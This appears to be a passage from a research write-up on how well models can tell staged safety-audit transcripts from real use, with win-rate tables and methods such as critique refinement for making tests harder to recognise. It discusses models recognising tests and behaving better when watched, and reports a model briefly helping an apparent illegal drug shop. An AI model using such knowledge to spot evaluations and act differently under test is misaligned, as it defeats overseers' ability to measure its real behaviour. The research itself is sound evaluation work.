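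### The win rate as an area under the ROC curve

We can interpret these figures with the likelihood ratio, although nothing guarantees that the judge uses one. Suppose a judge sees transcripts a and b and knows that one came from P and the other from Q, with either order equally likely. The probability that a is the test is proportional to Q(a) × P(b), and the probability that b is the test is proportional to P(a) × Q(b). The first is larger exactly when

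Q(a)/P(a) > Q(b)/P(b).

The best judge therefore picks the transcript with the higher ratio as the test, and it is right whenever the staged transcript has the higher ratio. The probability that it is right, counting ties as half, is the area under the ROC curve, so the win rate is 1 minus that area.

The switch-counting test for 20 tosses has an area of 0.90. Given an invented record and a genuine one, a judge who counted switches would therefore rank the invented one as more realistic 10% of the time, the same rate as for Sonnet 4.6.

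Several results show that the judges don't simply rank transcripts by the true ratio. In a separate experiment, the lighter model Haiku 4.5 ranked ordinary audits above real transcripts in 66% of pairs. A ranking by the true ratio cannot do worse than chance, so Haiku's estimate of what real use looks like, what tests look like, or both must have been wrong.

Putting the developer's instructions before the conversation instead of after it in each transcript's file also changed the win rates, especially for Opus 4.7. The likelihood ratio would not change, because the contents are the same.

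Some judgements are also inconsistent with each other, so no single score for each transcript could produce them. In 13 of 250 comparisons, the judge preferred the real transcript to staged transcript A, and A to staged transcript B, but its choice between the real transcript and B depended on which it saw first.

### Whose P is the judge using?

P could mean the 40 transcripts, everything that people actually do with the model, or the judge's estimate of real use. The judge can use only its estimate, which comes from its training and the prompt. The real conversations it is given come from the 40 transcripts, and conversations with safety researchers and vulnerable users are not typical of all use.

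A judge with a poor idea of P or Q picks out the test less often than an ideal judge would. A win rate of 10% therefore suggests that an ideal judge could pick out the test at least 90% of the time. But a win rate near 50% wouldn't show that the tests are realistic, because the judge might be bad at the task.

The right P depends on the purpose. If we want to know whether a test resembles what users do, P should be actual use. If we worry that a model will recognise the test and behave better than usual, the model's own idea of real use matters more, so there is good reason to use the tested model as the judge. Even then, the comparison is easier than what the model faces in a test, where it sees one conversation, with nothing to compare it with and no warning that a test is likely.

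A judge might also recognise a test by its subject, since few real users give a coding agent the chance to copy itself to another computer. We can split the ratio for a transcript into two factors:

Q(x)/P(x) = [Q(task)/P(task)] × [Q(rest given the task)/P(rest given the task)].

Ahlqvist and colleagues in effect remove the first factor by starting each audit with the opening message of a real Claude Code session and comparing the resulting transcript with that session. Both transcripts then have the same task, so only the simulated environment can reveal which one is the test. They tried two ways of making these audits more realistic, but the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 even with the better one.

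### Making tests harder to recognise

One of the two methods, critique refinement, uses the judge's assessments of realism to improve the test. The auditor drafts its next action, a copy of the tested model criticises the draft, and the auditor revises it. Another copy then picks the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor worked on four drafts at a time, and each draft went through two rounds of criticism.

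| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The second method runs the tested model in the same software that real users have, such as Claude Code, with its usual instructions and tools. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

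Critique refinement searches for transcripts that satisfy a critic, and such searches tend to exploit the critic's weaknesses. The researchers checked for this by having GPT-5.5 judge Opus 4.8's transcripts and Opus 4.8 judge GPT-5.5's. Both methods still raised the win rate under either judge, so the gains don't depend on one model's quirks.

They also tried a simpler search, in which the auditor produced several versions of each scenario and they kept the one with the highest win rate. For Sonnet 4.6, the selected versions had a win rate of 26%, but this fell to 18% when the researchers selected on one half of the real transcripts and measured on the other half. The first figure was higher because the researchers had chosen and scored the versions with the same comparisons.

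An auditor can also make a test look real by no longer testing anything. GPT-5.5's score for how well the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with critique refinement, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains in realism remained in the scenarios where the audit stayed close to its instructions.

In more realistic audits, the average score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the tested model was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The ordinary audit made this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every request. In the more realistic version, the instructions read like those of an ordinary online shop, and Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and returned a ranked list before it realised what it was doing and stopped. This version also hid the harm better, so we can't tell how much of the change came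 from Sonnet 4.6 no longer recognising a test.
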